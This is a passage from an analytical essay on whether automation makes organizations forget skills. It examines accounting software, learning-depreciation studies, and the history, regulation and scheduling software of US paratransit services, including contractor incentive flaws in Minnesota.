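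The case provides much less evidence about whether the accountants could still question the program's objective, because the program applied the tax rules correctly and there is no sign that it served the firm's clients badly. To show that they no longer could, researchers would need a different kind of case. For example, if the program chose a depreciation schedule that was legal and correctly calculated but bad for a particular client, researchers could check whether anyone objected.

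The lost "luxury feature" is the closest thing to such evidence. The accountants could not contribute much to decisions about what the new system should do because they did not know what the old one did. If staff don't know that a step exists, they can't argue for keeping it. They would plausibly also struggle to argue that a step was misguided. But the managers had also ignored some of the accountants' requests, so better-informed accountants might have lost the argument anyway.

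### How quickly do organizations forget?

Economists have measured forgetting more precisely, though in work that no software had taken over. They usually treat experience as a stock that shrinks when people stop adding to it:

$$E_t = \lambda E_{t-1} + q_t$$

Here $E_t$ is the organization's experience in period $t$, $q_t$ is the experience it has recently gained by doing the work, and $\lambda$ is the share of old experience it retains. If $\lambda$ is 1, the organization forgets nothing.

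In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard applied this to the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. By the 112th plane, the labor needed had fallen to about a sixth of what the first one took, but then it rose again. Output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and a model in which experience never fades could not explain why later planes took more work. Benkard estimated $\lambda$ at 0.96 a month, which means that about 61% of the company's experience remained after a year ($0.96^{12} \approx 0.61$). Benkard could not tell from the data how much of the loss came from workers forgetting and how much from workers leaving or changing jobs.

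David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used ambulance records from Mississippi to separate the effects of staff turnover and fading individual skills. They tracked individual paramedics and measured how long it took to get injured patients to hospital. Companies retained about 70% of their experience after three months and roughly 25% after a year. Assuming that complete beginners replaced the people who left, turnover caused about 62% of the forgetting, and the fading skills of those who stayed caused 38%.

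Despite these percentages, the effect on the service was small. A 50% increase in a paramedic's experience shortened the average 36-minute response by about 40 seconds. By the same estimates, losing three quarters of that experience would add about two minutes. That delay could matter to a badly injured patient, but the paramedic would still be able to do the job.

Researchers also disagree about the rate of forgetting. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, found, partly from American wartime shipbuilding, that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. Thompson (2007) went back to the shipbuilding records in the National Archives, allowed for changes in what the yards were building, and estimated a much lower rate of depreciation that "may well be zero". An apparent loss of experience can come from a change in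 the work itself, so a single figure should not be carried over from aircraft or ambulances to office software.

Better evidence that individuals get worse without practice comes from American military doctors, whom the services send on combat deployments almost at random. Fitzgerald, Gupta and Schwab (2026), in *Physician Learning and Forgetting*, found that readmissions rose by 48% in the first two months after a surgeon returned. Surgeons recovered their usual performance within six months of resuming practice. Obstetricians, however, performed more cesarean sections for up to nine months, which the researchers interpret as a deeper change in clinical judgment. This slower recovery is worrying because overseeing software is more like judging when to operate than like using surgical skill, though it is only one measure in one specialty.

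The surgeons recovered because they went back to operating. Employees don't go back to work that a program has taken over unless someone withdraws the program. When an experienced paramedic leaves, the replacement slowly gains experience by attending accidents. But an accountant who arrives after automation may never gain experience of the automated work, so the firm could lose much of its remaining knowledge when people like Sue retire.

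### When losing a skill is a gain

People have always given up skills when better tools came along, and they were mostly right to. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues mention drivers of automatic cars who no longer know how to change gear. Keeping up a useless skill takes time that people could spend learning something else. David and Brachet note that new technology makes some of an experienced employee's experience obsolete, so it may also matter less when that person leaves.

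The accounting firm's program saved time, removed errors that had kept the tax office asking questions, and spared the accountants work they disliked. Seven years of those benefits might well outweigh two difficult years of relearning, though nobody appears to have added up the costs. The worst difficulties also came from withdrawing the program without replacing what it did, and some would say the lesson is to manage replacements better. Automation doesn't always leave people less skilled, either. In their 2018 paper, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite one study that found no deskilling from an enterprise system and another in which workers knew less about the task but more about the software.

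Rinta-Kahila and colleagues separate obsolete skills from needed ones by asking whether workers are still accountable for a task they no longer understand. By this test, selecting gears is an obsolete skill for drivers of automatic cars, who don't have to answer for how the gearbox does it. The accountants had to answer for their clients' tax reports, and misconduct could in extreme cases lead to prison, so they still needed to understand fixed-asset accounting.

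The test requires only that someone be able to tell whether a report is right, and a few accountants who regularly work through cases by hand might be enough. A firm could also pay its vendor to check the reports and accept the liability. The skill would then be obsolete for the firm but not for the vendor, which would have more bargaining power when the contract came up for renewal.

Accountability works well as a test when someone outside the organization will notice a mistake and demand an answer, as the tax agency eventually did with the accounting firm. It works less well for the capacity to question objectives, because an organization may never have to answer for choosing a poor one. If a transit agency's vans run on time but nearly empty, riders have little reason to complain, and the agency could conclude that it no longer needs anyone who knows how to redesign the service.

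## Did transit agencies forget how to design paratransit?

Ned Einstein believes that American transit agencies stopped caring about design, and that software gave them an excuse. In an account published by Einstein's consulting firm, Transportation Alternatives, the trouble began in 1991, when the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) began to require agencies with ordinary bus routes to run paratransit alongside them. Agencies that had spent decades running fixed routes didn't know how, so most hired private contractors, few of which knew more than they did. Scheduling software came onto the market at about the same time. When board members asked about high costs and late vans, managers could now answer, "We even have computers operating the system." Agencies then lost interest in designing an efficient service, and cut costs by certifying fewer riders and making the service hard to use.

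Einstein knows the field well. Besides writing the federal manual, Einstein once ran a paratransit company and has since worked as an expert witness in about 600 lawsuits. But an expert witness mostly sees services after something has gone wrong.

### How Tulsa carried ten people an hour

Einstein's main evidence is a comparison of two services from the late 1970s. According to Transportation Alternatives, Boston ran 11 vehicles in a dense area of 22 square miles and carried 1.5 passengers per vehicle hour, while Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran six vehicles in a sparser area of 50 square miles and carried 10.7.

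Boston's riders could go anywhere in the area at any time, as long as a van had room. Tulsa sorted trips by purpose. People going to work, school, shops and meal programs rode full-size city buses, mostly on subscription trips, which are bookings that repeat at the same time each day or week. Medical and social trips usually went by van, and riders booked them one at a time at a higher fare.

Einstein gives an example of how such a day might run. A bus takes people to work and school until 9:30, makes some medical and social trips, drops off a group of grocery shoppers, and takes another group to a lunch program by noon. It then takes the shoppers home, drops off a second group of shoppers, and picks up the lunch group. After taking the second group of shoppers home, it takes people home from work and school. The bus carries other passengers while these groups shop or eat, and staff fit individual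 trips into the remaining gaps.

Einstein attributes differences in performance to six factors:

- The booking format matters because planners can group repeating trips more easily than trips booked at short notice.
- The type of trip matters because most people can use the nearest supermarket, but few can use the nearest doctor.
- Eligibility matters because older people without disabilities take more of the trips that are easy to group.
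- The number of vehicles relative to the number and spread of riders affects how far a van must go for its next passenger.
- The cost of the service, or the contractor's rate, affects the cost per trip.
- The service concept is the way an agency deploys its vehicles across its area and through the day.

Tulsa did well on four of these, but its vehicles were thinly spread and its costs per hour were fairly high. Einstein's list of things that matter little by themselves is longer and more surprising, and includes wages, the size of the area, and the skill of schedulers and dispatchers.

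### What the buses explain

The original figures are in the federal study, *Special Paratransit Service for Elderly and Handicapped Persons* (Einstein, 1981), which covered 30 services in 18 cities. A research team visited them between July 1979 and January 1980. The study lists 10.71 trips per hour at a cost of \$1.95 per trip for Tulsa, and 1.5 trips per hour at \$11.62 per trip for Boston. These are Einstein's own numbers, so they don't independently confirm the later article, but they show that Einstein was not relying on a rosy memory.

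The study's explanation makes Tulsa's result less impressive, though. Einstein wrote that Tulsa reached 10.71 largely because three of its six vehicles were full-size buses carrying big groups, including disabled schoolchildren whom drivers collected 30 at a time. Suppose all six vehicles worked equal hours and the three smaller ones carried 3 passengers an hour each. The buses must then have carried about 18 an hour each, and without them Tulsa would have looked ordinary. But in the same study, school accounts for under 4% of Tulsa's trips and shopping for a third. Either the study counted the children's outings under another heading, or shoppers contributed more to the result than Einstein's explanation suggests.

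Einstein checked each service for six choices that make group trips easier. Tulsa, Corpus Christi, Des Moines and Portland, Maine, had made all six, but the last three carried only 3.1 to 3.6 passengers an hour, which was still at least twice as many as Boston. A manager who copied Tulsa's choices without having its busloads of passengers should probably have expected about 3.5 passengers an hour rather than 10.

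According to the later article, Boston's service went largely to medical trips, which are hard to group, but in the original 1981 table, 41% of its trips were for work and 26% were medical. This arguably makes Boston's design look worse, because commuters travel at predictable times, although their homes and jobs may have been scattered.

Tulsa's efficiency made the service worse for riders. Most of the service carried only a limited number of people, at certain times, to a few places, and rides and waits were often long and uncertain. Riders had to phone for a return trip even when they already knew what time they would finish, and Einstein reported that waits of an hour or two after that call were not uncommon. Some buses had no lifts, so drivers picked children up out of their wheelchairs and carried them aboard.

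In 1981, Einstein compared efficiency and quality of service to the two ends of a seesaw, and warned that trips per hour were a poor measure of how well anyone managed a system because they mostly reflected the kind of service a community had chosen. The later article claims nearly the opposite, that the better a system seems for its users, the less it seems to cost, but the earlier view fits Tulsa better.

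### What the ADA took away

The ADA gives riders rights that conflict with several parts of Tulsa's design. The Federal Transit Administration's *Assessment of ADA Complementary Paratransit Service Capacity Constraints* (2002), which examined Tulsa, explains the ban on capacity constraints. An agency may not cap the number of trips or put eligible riders on a waiting list for them. It also may not run the service in a way that regularly causes a significant number of refusals, late pickups or excessively long rides. Other parts of the same federal regulations cover trip purpose, subscriptions, pickup times and fares.

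| Tulsa's practice around 1979 | The ADA rule | What an agency may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Set aside times and vehicles for particular trip purposes | No priorities or restrictions by purpose, except for subscriptions | Favor trips that group well when awarding subscriptions |
| Built the day around subscriptions | Subscriptions may take at most half the trips available at any time of day, unless there is spare capacity | Use them for up to half of the service, or more when vans have room |
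| Let riders wait and ride for a long time | No pattern of refusals, late pickups or excessively long rides | Negotiate a pickup up to an hour earlier or later than requested |
| Charged less for subscription trips | No fare above twice the ordinary bus fare for a similar trip | Discount the trips that are easiest to group |

Einstein replies that agencies use the law as an excuse. Transportation Alternatives points out that agencies may still charge less for trips booked in advance, or nothing for subscriptions, and may divide their area into zones if fares stay under the limit. This is correct but incomplete. The rules also set a minimum, so an agency can run a shopping bus as an extra service while still offering ordinary trips to anyone who prefers them.

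But Tulsa could tell shoppers when to travel, whereas an agency today has to persuade them. Where the bus fare is \$1, the agency can charge at most \$2 for paratransit, so even a free shopping bus saves the rider only \$2 a trip. It is unclear whether that would change many people's plans. Einstein found in 1981 that fares had almost no effect on performance, but that analysis compared general fare levels across cities, not discounts for group trips.

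The evidence on zones supports Einstein more. The 1981 study lists nine services that mainly carried disabled people. The two that divided their areas into zones, Lincoln and Baton Rouge, carried 2.5 and 2.6 passengers an hour, while the median for the other seven was 1.6. Two cities are too few to prove much, and one of the unzoned services, in Lowell, Massachusetts, carried 4.1 in a very small area. Still, the comparison suggests that design made a difference even without large groups of healthy older shoppers.

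### Has productivity fallen since 1991?

Einstein says that few paratransit services today carry even two passengers per vehicle service hour. The 1981 study gives 22 figures for trips per hour, with a median of about 3.1. At first sight, productivity has dropped by more than a third.

Most of that gap could come from a change in who rides. The ADA requires service for people whose disabilities prevent them from using ordinary buses, but many early services also carried older people without disabilities. In the 1981 study, the median was 3.5 for the six services that mainly carried older people and 1.8 for the nine that mainly carried disabled people. If today's services carry just under two, they do about as well as the early services with similar riders.

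The shift in riders also began well before 1991. Federal regulations in April 1976 required communities to make special efforts for people who could not use ordinary transit. All nine communities in the study whose main services were running before then accepted older people without disabilities, compared with only three of the nine whose services started afterwards. Einstein noted at the time that rules shifting service toward disabled people had hurt financial performance, because those trips cost more to provide. So the law was already reducing productivity years before Einstein thinks software arrived.

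The figures are also hard to compare. Many of the early services counted drivers' lunch breaks as working time, which makes their productivity look lower than it would on a stricter measure. They also defined trips differently. Those differences could hide a real decline. Agencies now have to take nearly every eligible trip requested, while early services could turn riders away when they ran out of vans. This change weakens an argument Einstein might add, that decades of better computers should have raised productivity and so flat productivity is itself a failure.

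Tulsa's paratransit service in 2002 was very different from the one it had in 1979. Private companies had replaced the transit agency's own staff in running the vehicles. The service area had grown from 50 square miles to the whole city, 183 square miles. The service provided about 187,000 trips in the 2000 fiscal year, nearly twice the 1979 rate. The Federal Transit Administration assessment lists goals of 2.0 passenger trips per vehicle hour for vans and 3.0 for sedans. These goals don't show whether managers had forgotten that Tulsa once reached 10.7 or understood why it no longer could.

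Einstein's claim that agencies saved money by restricting eligibility gets some support there. The number of certified riders fell from 5,375 to 3,314 in a year, and the coordinator attributed this to stricter reviews. But if the agency was trying to reduce demand, it wasn't succeeding. In 2001, 93% of applicants received some form of certification, and ridership in the first half of the 2002 fiscal year was 13% higher than a year earlier.

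*SEPTA, MetroLink Tulsa Redefine Paratransit Through RideCo Partnership* (Roman, 2025) reports a more recent Tulsa figure, 1.8 passengers per vehicle hour, as an achievement. The same number appears in a case study by RideCo, which sold Tulsa its scheduling software, so the two sources are not independent. The new service covers 244 square miles, according to RideCo, and Roman gives its average pickup wait as seven minutes. It resembles Boston's old service more than Tulsa's old one, and it carries slightly more passengers per vehicle hour than Boston's did. The drop from 10.7 to 1.8 therefore doesn't show that Tulsa lost more than 80% of its efficiency.

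### Was there much to forget?

Boston's result is hard to reconcile with Einstein's history. The city's service was already inefficient more than a decade before 1991, so neither the ADA nor the software that arrived with it can have caused this. Boston was not unusual, since eight of the study's 22 figures were below two passengers an hour.

In 1981, Einstein thought that very few services had mastered even the basics. Almost all seemed haphazardly designed, and cities had no formal way to learn from one another. The average arrangement had lasted about two and a half years. Uncertain funding had prevented long-range planning in 17 of the 18 communities. Cities with severe winters tended to offer pickups only at the curb, which many disabled people could not reach over ice and snow, while warm cities were more likely to send drivers to the door.

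Several habits that Einstein now associates with the ADA era were already common by 1979. The 1981 study suggests that some communities had done nothing until the 1976 regulations forced them to, whereas Einstein says communities once provided paratransit because they wanted to. Disability groups and individuals brought 21 major lawsuits over transit during the 1970s. None of the 18 communities did any significant marketing, which was a way to avoid more demand than the vans could meet. Boston already used a private contractor. Most agencies had probably never known how to design an efficient service, so they couldn't have forgotten how in 1991.

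A few agencies did know how to design paratransit, and Portland may be the best example. Its managers concentrated service in a central area of 22 square miles, where 68% of the county's elderly and disabled people lived, and divided the other 838 square miles into eight sectors. They gave preference to drivers who lived in those sectors and let them take the vans home at night, so each driver's commute became a passenger run into the city. Portland and Boston each deployed 11 vehicles and paid similar wages, but Portland's trips cost \$3.66 each and averaged 25 miles, while Boston's cost \$11.62 and averaged 4 miles. Portland carried mostly older people and made them wait and ride for about an hour each, so part of its advantage came from riders' willingness to tolerate slow service. Still, its managers had clearly thought about system design, and their successors could lose that skill.

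Orange County, California, is a better example of people questioning what a service was for. Einstein described it as the only community in the study that had tried to design around the different needs of older and disabled riders. Disabled people could travel across the county without changing vehicles, every day of the year. The service carried 1.6 passengers an hour at \$14.42 a trip, among the worst results in the study, and a manager who judged it by productivity would have called it a failure. The county had created it after disabled residents sued, so it was riders who challenged the old objective, and they didn't need to know how to build a schedule to do so.

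### Three returns to manual scheduling

Transportation Alternatives reports that in 2002 Einstein helped three operators whose service had "practically collapsed" after their own staff began running software they had bought. The operators were in Edmonton, Canada, in Rhode Island, and at the District of Columbia's public school system. All three went back to scheduling by hand until someone could repair the software and until drivers and passengers could adjust to it.

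Einstein took part in these rescues and is the only witness cited for them. If the account is accurate, it is mild evidence that software had not already destroyed the older skills, because all three operators still had them or could recover them with a consultant's help. The operators had also noticed that something was badly wrong, but a near-collapse is obvious. The account doesn't show whether they could have recognized a schedule that ran smoothly but wasted a third of its vehicle hours.

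The ADA doesn't apply in Canada, so it cannot explain what went wrong in Edmonton. Einstein thinks the staff at all three operators made the schedules too tight because they were eager to save money. He says the software's developer responded to a lawsuit over late and refused trips in Rochester, New York, by changing the assumed travel speeds, which added 30% to running times. These are failures to set parameters sensibly, and people can make and correct them without asking whether the service has the right design.

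### Lost skill or unread manuals?

Einstein puts scheduling skill among the things that barely affect performance, though Einstein's regret that agencies replaced people who had "a feel for operations" sounds like a complaint about lost tacit knowledge. By Einstein's account of scheduling, an agency that lost its best night scheduler would have lost very little, because a program will do better than a poor scheduler and only slightly better than a good one, and neither can make up for a badly designed service.

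Einstein's low ranking of scheduling skill is less secure than the rest of the list. Scheduling skill was not among the 14 variables the 1981 study examined. Einstein may have concluded from experience that it matters little, but Einstein also says from experience that a good driver can run a difficult route about 30% more efficiently than a poor one. It would be strange if a scheduler's skill hardly mattered when a driver's matters that much.

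If Einstein is right about scheduling, the important knowledge was in writing, so it could not leave with retiring schedulers. The second volume of the federal manual listed 28 design decisions, with the most important first, and explained how each affected the others. SYSTAN's *Paratransit Handbook* was another guide to planning and design for officials and operators. Einstein says that the best systems were slowly reshaped as the principles emerged, which would mean that some agencies used the knowledge before 1991. But Transportation Alternatives also says that many of today's services have "still never adopted" the study's findings. If so, the agencies running those services never took the advice, rather than forgetting it.

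Software could still have made matters worse. In a service built around subscriptions, a booking clerk who gets a new request can look for someone making a similar trip and try to persuade one of the riders to shift a little. Einstein regards every such change as a chance to improve the schedule. Clerks who do this for years will learn which trips go together and what riders are willing to give up, and some might suggest a shopping bus. They don't learn this when a program inserts each request by itself. Einstein even considers the greatest benefit of computerization to be that managers can run operations precisely without fully understanding them, but this gives managers little reason to open a design manual.

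It is plausible that transit agencies forgot how to design paratransit, but an unwanted legal duty and a contract that makes someone else responsible for the service could have the same effect as forgetting. A researcher could test whether the knowledge is missing now without reconstructing the situation in 1991. Paratransit managers would read descriptions of the old Tulsa, Boston and Portland services with the results removed. They would then predict which service carried the most people per hour, say what its riders gave up, and identify the parts that the ADA still allows. The test could include managers at agencies that schedule by hand, managers at agencies that have used software for decades, and managers who have never built a route.

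## Can transit agencies tell when paratransit software or contracts waste money?

An agency that knows little about system design may still be able to judge whether it gets good value from the software and contractors it pays for. To do so, it needs some idea of what good value is, and early buyers of scheduling software had little information to base one on.

In *Effect of Computer-Assisted Scheduling and Dispatching Systems on Paratransit Service Quality* (2002), Pagano, Metaxatos and King studied an operator with 29 vehicles around Peoria, Illinois. After it computerized its scheduling, its vans were on time more often, riders were more satisfied and fewer of them reported refusals. The operator also used the software to get more out of each van, which made rides slightly longer, and callers had to hold more often. Metaxatos and Pagano found small efficiency gains at the same operator,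 but they could not properly compare revenue hours or how full the vans were because the records from before the software were too poor.

Scheduling by hand had therefore not given this operator a way to check its own efficiency. The new software probably made checking easier, because it logged odometer readings and the times of each trip leg.

Impressions were less reliable than records. Metaxatos and Pagano cite an evaluation in Winston-Salem in which intuitive readings of the usual measures suggested gains in ridership and productivity that statistical tests did not support. *How Effective Is Computer-Assisted Scheduling and Dispatching in Paratransit?* (Pagano, Metaxatos and King, 2001) reports a national survey in which half of the operators were not using the major features of their new systems. Before-and-after comparisons generally didn't show the dramatic efficiency gains operators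 had hoped for.

### More trips per van, but no visible saving

*Benchmarking Best Practices of Demand Responsive Transit Systems* (Dessouky, Palmer and Abdelmaguid, 2003) compared 62 large agencies using federal data for 1997 to 1999. Agencies with scheduling software got about 12,000 more passenger miles per vehicle each year, but their operating costs were no lower. A follow-up, *Factors Influencing Productivity and Operating Cost of Demand Responsive Transit* (Palmer, Dessouky and Zhou, 2008), covered 67 agencies and used data up to 2002. It found the same gain in passenger miles and about 1,100 more trips per vehicle, but again no saving in operating costs.

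If each van carries roughly a quarter more trips, the cost per trip should fall. Dessouky and colleagues suspected that training and other costs of introducing the software had offset the benefit. The surveys may instead have missed a real saving. In 2002 the average trip cost \$20.63, with a standard deviation of about \$10 between agencies, and only 11 of the 67 agencies in the follow-up still grouped trips entirely by hand. With that much variation and so few agencies for comparison, a saving of \$4 a trip could easily go undetected.

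The gain in output is also uncertain, because agencies that bought software may already have differed from the others. When Palmer and colleagues compared the same agencies before and after adopting a technology or management practice, they found no significant changes.

The findings on contracts would have confused a manager even more. In the first study, agencies that paid contractors bonuses got about 7,000 fewer passenger miles per vehicle. Many of them tied the bonus only to on-time pickups, so contractors may have run emptier vans to be punctual. The journal version, *Impacts of Management Practices and Advanced Technologies on Demand Responsive Transit Systems* (Palmer, Dessouky and Abdelmaguid, 2004), concludes that bonuses also raised operating costs. Agencies that used penalties had costs about \$2 a trip higher in the first study, but lower costs and more output per vehicle in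 the second. Only 19 agencies answered both surveys, and when the researchers pooled the 1999 data from the two groups, the link between penalties and output disappeared.

### A measure that makes sharing look wasteful

The first study also found a flaw in how the industry measured itself. Agencies count miles as revenue miles whenever a van is available to carry passengers, even if it is empty, but exclude the trips from the depot to the first pickup and from the last drop-off back to the depot.

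Dessouky and colleagues describe two riders who start near each other and are going to places near each other. If the van carries them separately, it drives 10 miles with the first rider, 10 miles back empty and 10 miles with the second. Including the 14 miles to and from the depot, 30 of its 44 miles, or 68%, are revenue miles. If the riders share the van, 15 of its 29 miles, or 52%, are revenue miles. Sharing saves 15 miles but makes the service look less productive by this measure.

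The researchers noticed because their first results showed that agencies with shared rides did worse, which they found hard to believe. They didn't need experience as dispatchers to know what the answer should look like.

Their replacement, passenger miles per vehicle, was also flawed. In the follow-up, agencies with more no-shows appeared to do better, probably because passengers already on board rode further while the van went to collect someone who wasn't there. Any detour has the same effect. The software in Peoria made shared rides slightly longer, so some of the 12,000 extra passenger miles may be distance that riders didn't want to travel.

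### Re-solving a day of routes in Minnesota

An agency can't tell from national averages whether its own routes are wasteful. *Improving Capacity Planning for Demand-Responsive Paratransit Services* (Gupta, Chen and colleagues, 2008) tested this for the routes of Metro Mobility, which provides paratransit in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. Two contractors, Laidlaw and Transit Team, ran the vans on routes built with a commercial program called Trapeze. Callers got a pickup time when they booked, so the program had to place each trip before later requests came in. The researchers took a day's finished routes from each contractor and recomputed them with all the day's trips known in advance.

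At first they kept each van's passengers and changed only the order and timing of the stops. Every pickup had to stay within 30 minutes of its scheduled time, nobody could ride for more than 90 minutes, and nobody could arrive late for an appointment or more than 45 minutes early.

| | Laidlaw, June 1, 2005 | Transit Team, May 9, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that day | 103 | 110 |
| Routes compared | 85 | 66 |
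| Hours in the original routes | 539.5 | 559.0 |
| Hours after re-solving | 509.5 | 533.6 |
| Passengers per revenue hour, before and after | 1.39, 1.47 | 1.60, 1.68 |

The hours fell by 5.6% for Laidlaw and 4.5% for Transit Team. The researchers also tried moving passengers between the two vans in 21 pairs of Laidlaw routes, which saved another 5.6% on average. They estimated savings of 5 to 10% of planned operating costs, or \$975,000 to \$1.95 million a year at Metro Mobility's 2004 spending. They thought the agency could realistically expect 5%, a figure Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2010) call conservative in *Improving the efficiency of demand-responsive paratransit services*.

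The estimated saving may be overstated. The researchers had one day of data per contractor, and nobody drove the new routes. Some of the saving also came from starting later. The new plan moved one nine-passenger Laidlaw van from a 2:00–6:07 p.m. run to 2:30–5:53. Reordering six stops cut 23 minutes of driving, but the total time fell by 44 minutes, largely because the first pickup moved to the last permitted minute. Sixteen of Laidlaw's routes saved exactly 30 minutes, which suggests the same thing happened there. Revenue hours run from the first pickup to the last drop-off, so a later start reduces the bill even if the van drives just as far. But the first rider waits half an hour, and any further delay makes the pickup late.

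The researchers also found that 18 of Laidlaw's 103 planned routes broke at least one of the agency's or the ADA's rules. They could find versions that followed the rules for seven of these, and those typically took longer. They left all 18 out of the comparison, so a plan that followed every rule would have saved less. Some of the violations may not have been real, because the researchers had to estimate travel times from distances and assumed the slower speed whenever a stop might fall in the rush hour. Even so, a list of the possible violations would have been useful to the agency, perhaps more useful than the savings estimate.

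### A contract that paid more for emptier vans

Gupta and colleagues found a second problem, unrelated to routing. Metro Mobility paid its contractors by the revenue hour and wanted them to carry at least 1.6 passengers per hour. If a contractor fell short, the agency deducted 0.25% of the month's bill, or 0.75% if the contractor carried fewer than 1.58.

In July 2004 Laidlaw carried 26,238 passengers and billed 17,669.65 hours at \$40.90, so it carried only 1.48 passengers per revenue hour. The payments work out as follows:

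$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{hours needed at the target} &= 26{,}238 / 1.6 = 16{,}398.75\\
\text{payment at the target} &= 16{,}398.75 \times 40.90 = \$670{,}709\\
\text{actual bill} &= 17{,}669.65 \times 40.90 = \$722{,}689\\
\text{penalty} &= 0.75\% \times 722{,}689 = \$5{,}420\\
\text{actual payment} &= 722{,}689 - 5{,}420 = \$717{,}269
\end{aligned}
$$

Laidlaw missed the target, paid the penalty and still received about \$46,560 more than it would have for meeting the target. (The published table gives the bill as \$772,688.69, but this is a misprint, since the hours, the rate and the table's own totals all imply \$722,688.69.)

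July was not a freak result. For a given number of passengers, a contractor with productivity $q$ and penalty $p$ receives more than it would at the target whenever

$$q < 1.6\,(1-p).$$

The smallest penalty, 0.25%, outweighed the extra billing only when productivity was between 1.596 and 1.6. The larger penalties applied to larger shortfalls, where the extra billing exceeded the penalty.

The contract also paid Laidlaw less when it performed better. In March 2004 Laidlaw carried 1.69 passengers per revenue hour, its best result of the year, and received about \$40,900 less than it would have at 1.6. Over the whole of 2004, the losses from good months partly offset the gains from bad ones, leaving Laidlaw about \$50,000 ahead. Laidlaw missed the target in each of the first eight months of 2005 and received about \$145,000 more than if it had met the target.

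These amounts are revenue, not profit, because Laidlaw had to pay drivers for the additional hours. It profited from July's 1,271 extra hours if they cost it less than about \$36.63 each. That is plausible, since the agency leased the vans to its contractors at a nominal price. Gupta and colleagues call this moral hazard, meaning that a contractor could profit by deliberately working less efficiently, but they do not show that Laidlaw did so. Productivity also tended to fall when fewer people travelled. This can't easily explain all of July's shortfall, because daily ridership was only 4% lower than in February, when Laidlaw's productivity was 1.62.

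The proposed remedy was to pay the contractor for the hours it would need at 1.6 passengers per hour, or at its actual productivity if that was higher, and to give it a share of any savings above the target.

The university researchers present the flaw as their own finding. The agency knew that productivity was low, because it deducted the penalties. It also had all the figures needed to see that the penalties were too small, and the calculation takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of routing. Accounting experience might well have helped someone spot the flaw, but thirty years as a night scheduler would have given no particular advantage.

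Metro Mobility was interested, however. Its project administrator, Dana Rude, backed the study from the beginning, helped to get the data and arranged meetings with the contractors. The state transportation department also supported the study. Managers who suspect waste and let outsiders look for it have some ability to check for it, even if they can't do the analysis themselves. Gupta and colleagues suggested employing an in-house operations research analyst to help compare Trapeze with its competitors and adapt it to the agency's needs. If Metro Mobility had never employed one, the software did not cause that gap in expertise.

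### Schedules that change all day

The Minnesota proposal was to re-solve the routes each night. Some agencies now use software that does this throughout the day. The National Academies' *Continuous Dynamic Optimization* (2023) describes reassigning trips in response to bookings, cancellations and problems on the road, without changing the pickup window the agency has confirmed with the rider. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consider Technology Vendor Sustainability Factors When Considering Deployment of New Automated Scheduling/Dispatching* (2023) summarizes what 11 agencies that use such software said in a 2022 survey and interviews.

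Dispatchers at these agencies spent less time looking ahead and rearranging trips. They dealt with whatever the software left unresolved, such as no-shows, breakdowns, drivers who needed directions and trips that still had no van. The agencies and vendors also stressed that someone has to understand the algorithm and its parameters in detail, because the parameters determine the balance between cost and quality. Vendors warned against changing several parameters at once, since nobody could then tell which change had caused the result.

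It is unclear who will acquire that understanding. Dispatchers who handle only exceptions see less of the ordinary schedule, so they may be slower to recognize that a setting is producing strange routes. But experimenting with parameters is also practice, and may prepare people to check the software better than scheduling by hand does. Someone who raises the assumed loading time can see the effect on the whole fleet, which a person scheduling by hand could hardly have tested. The Department of Transportation's summary describes these experiments as laborious, so the benefit depends on whether an agency gives anyone the time to do them.

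The agencies also recommended switching the software off if drivers' tablets or communications fail. Otherwise, it will keep changing plans without data on where the vans are, and the drivers won't see the changes. When the software is off, dispatchers must do the planning that it normally does, so agencies that follow this advice still need dispatchers who can plan trips themselves.

### Idle vans in Washington

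A larger inefficiency came to light at a contractor for MetroAccess, the paratransit service in the Washington, DC, area. Chen, Rahman and colleagues worked with the contractor's software vendor, IT Curves, to replace the program's scheduling method (*Empowering MetroAccess Service with Nested Decomposition and Service Type Integration*, 2025).

The old method, from the 1990s, processed a few trips at a time, roughly in order of pickup, and inserted the one that added the least cost to the schedule. It never moved a trip once it was placed. The vendor's version opened a new route only if no existing route could take the trip, to avoid the fixed cost of another route. A van could therefore stand idle for a long time between passengers if a later trip technically fitted its route.

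The new method divides the day into overlapping periods, builds many candidate routes in each, and chooses the best combination. It can revise earlier choices and send awkward trips to taxis or Uber. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on five weekdays in January 2024, with 1,420 to 1,574 trip requests a day. The new method cut driving distance by 22%, idle time by 89% and daily cost by \$13,078, or 15.6%. They estimated this would save the contractor \$4.5 million a year.

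Some of the improvement came from outsourcing, because the new method sent 7% of the trips to other providers. The annual estimate is also based on a small sample of five winter weekdays, and two of the researchers worked for the vendor. Even so, the 89% reduction in idle time is too large to dismiss.

Drivers must have noticed that they were sitting in parked vans, and managers could see the gaps on the schedule, but they could not tell how much of that time was avoidable. Some waiting is inevitable when riders choose their own pickup times, and nobody can know how much without producing a better schedule. Chen and colleagues say their main motivation was the gap between academic methods and commercial software, so the project does not seem to have begun with a complaint about idle vans. Dozens of other operators used the same vendor's program.

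This is the best candidate for a case of software hiding waste. An experienced scheduler working by hand might have objected to a long gap in the middle of a route, while a manager who had bought an optimization program could reasonably have assumed the gap was necessary. But no hand-made schedule exists for those five days to compare with, and a person scheduling about 1,500 trips might have left even more vans idle.

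### What supervisors knew in Chattanooga

Chattanooga's transit agency helped develop its own software with researchers from three universities. *Deploying Mobility-On-Demand for All by Optimizing Paratransit Services*, by Pavia, Rogers and colleagues, describes a program that uses a freely available solver to minimize total travel cost. In discussions with the agency, the researchers learned that its staff considered things that weren't in the model. For example, a supervisor might know that a disabled passenger has trusted one driver for years and feels comfortable boarding with that driver's help.

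Pavia and colleagues hypothesize that people need to adjust the software's schedules, so they let supervisors drag trips from one van to another. The program warns supervisors if a change would break a time window, but they can make it anyway. This keeps them in practice, and it shows that at least some people in transit agencies can still name something the software's objective leaves out. The researchers report that their approach outperformed the agency's existing methods. To find out whether supervisors usually improve the schedules, they would have to compare edited and unedited ones, including how riders felt about them.

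In the 2008 follow-up study of other agencies, however, those whose staff revised routes by hand during the day carried about 1,800 fewer trips per vehicle a year. Palmer and colleagues think people struggle to work out how one change affects the rest of the fleet. The cause could also run the other way, since staff have to make more changes where more things go wrong. The comparison is fragile because only nine agencies left these revisions entirely to software.

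### Choosing trips for taxis in Boston

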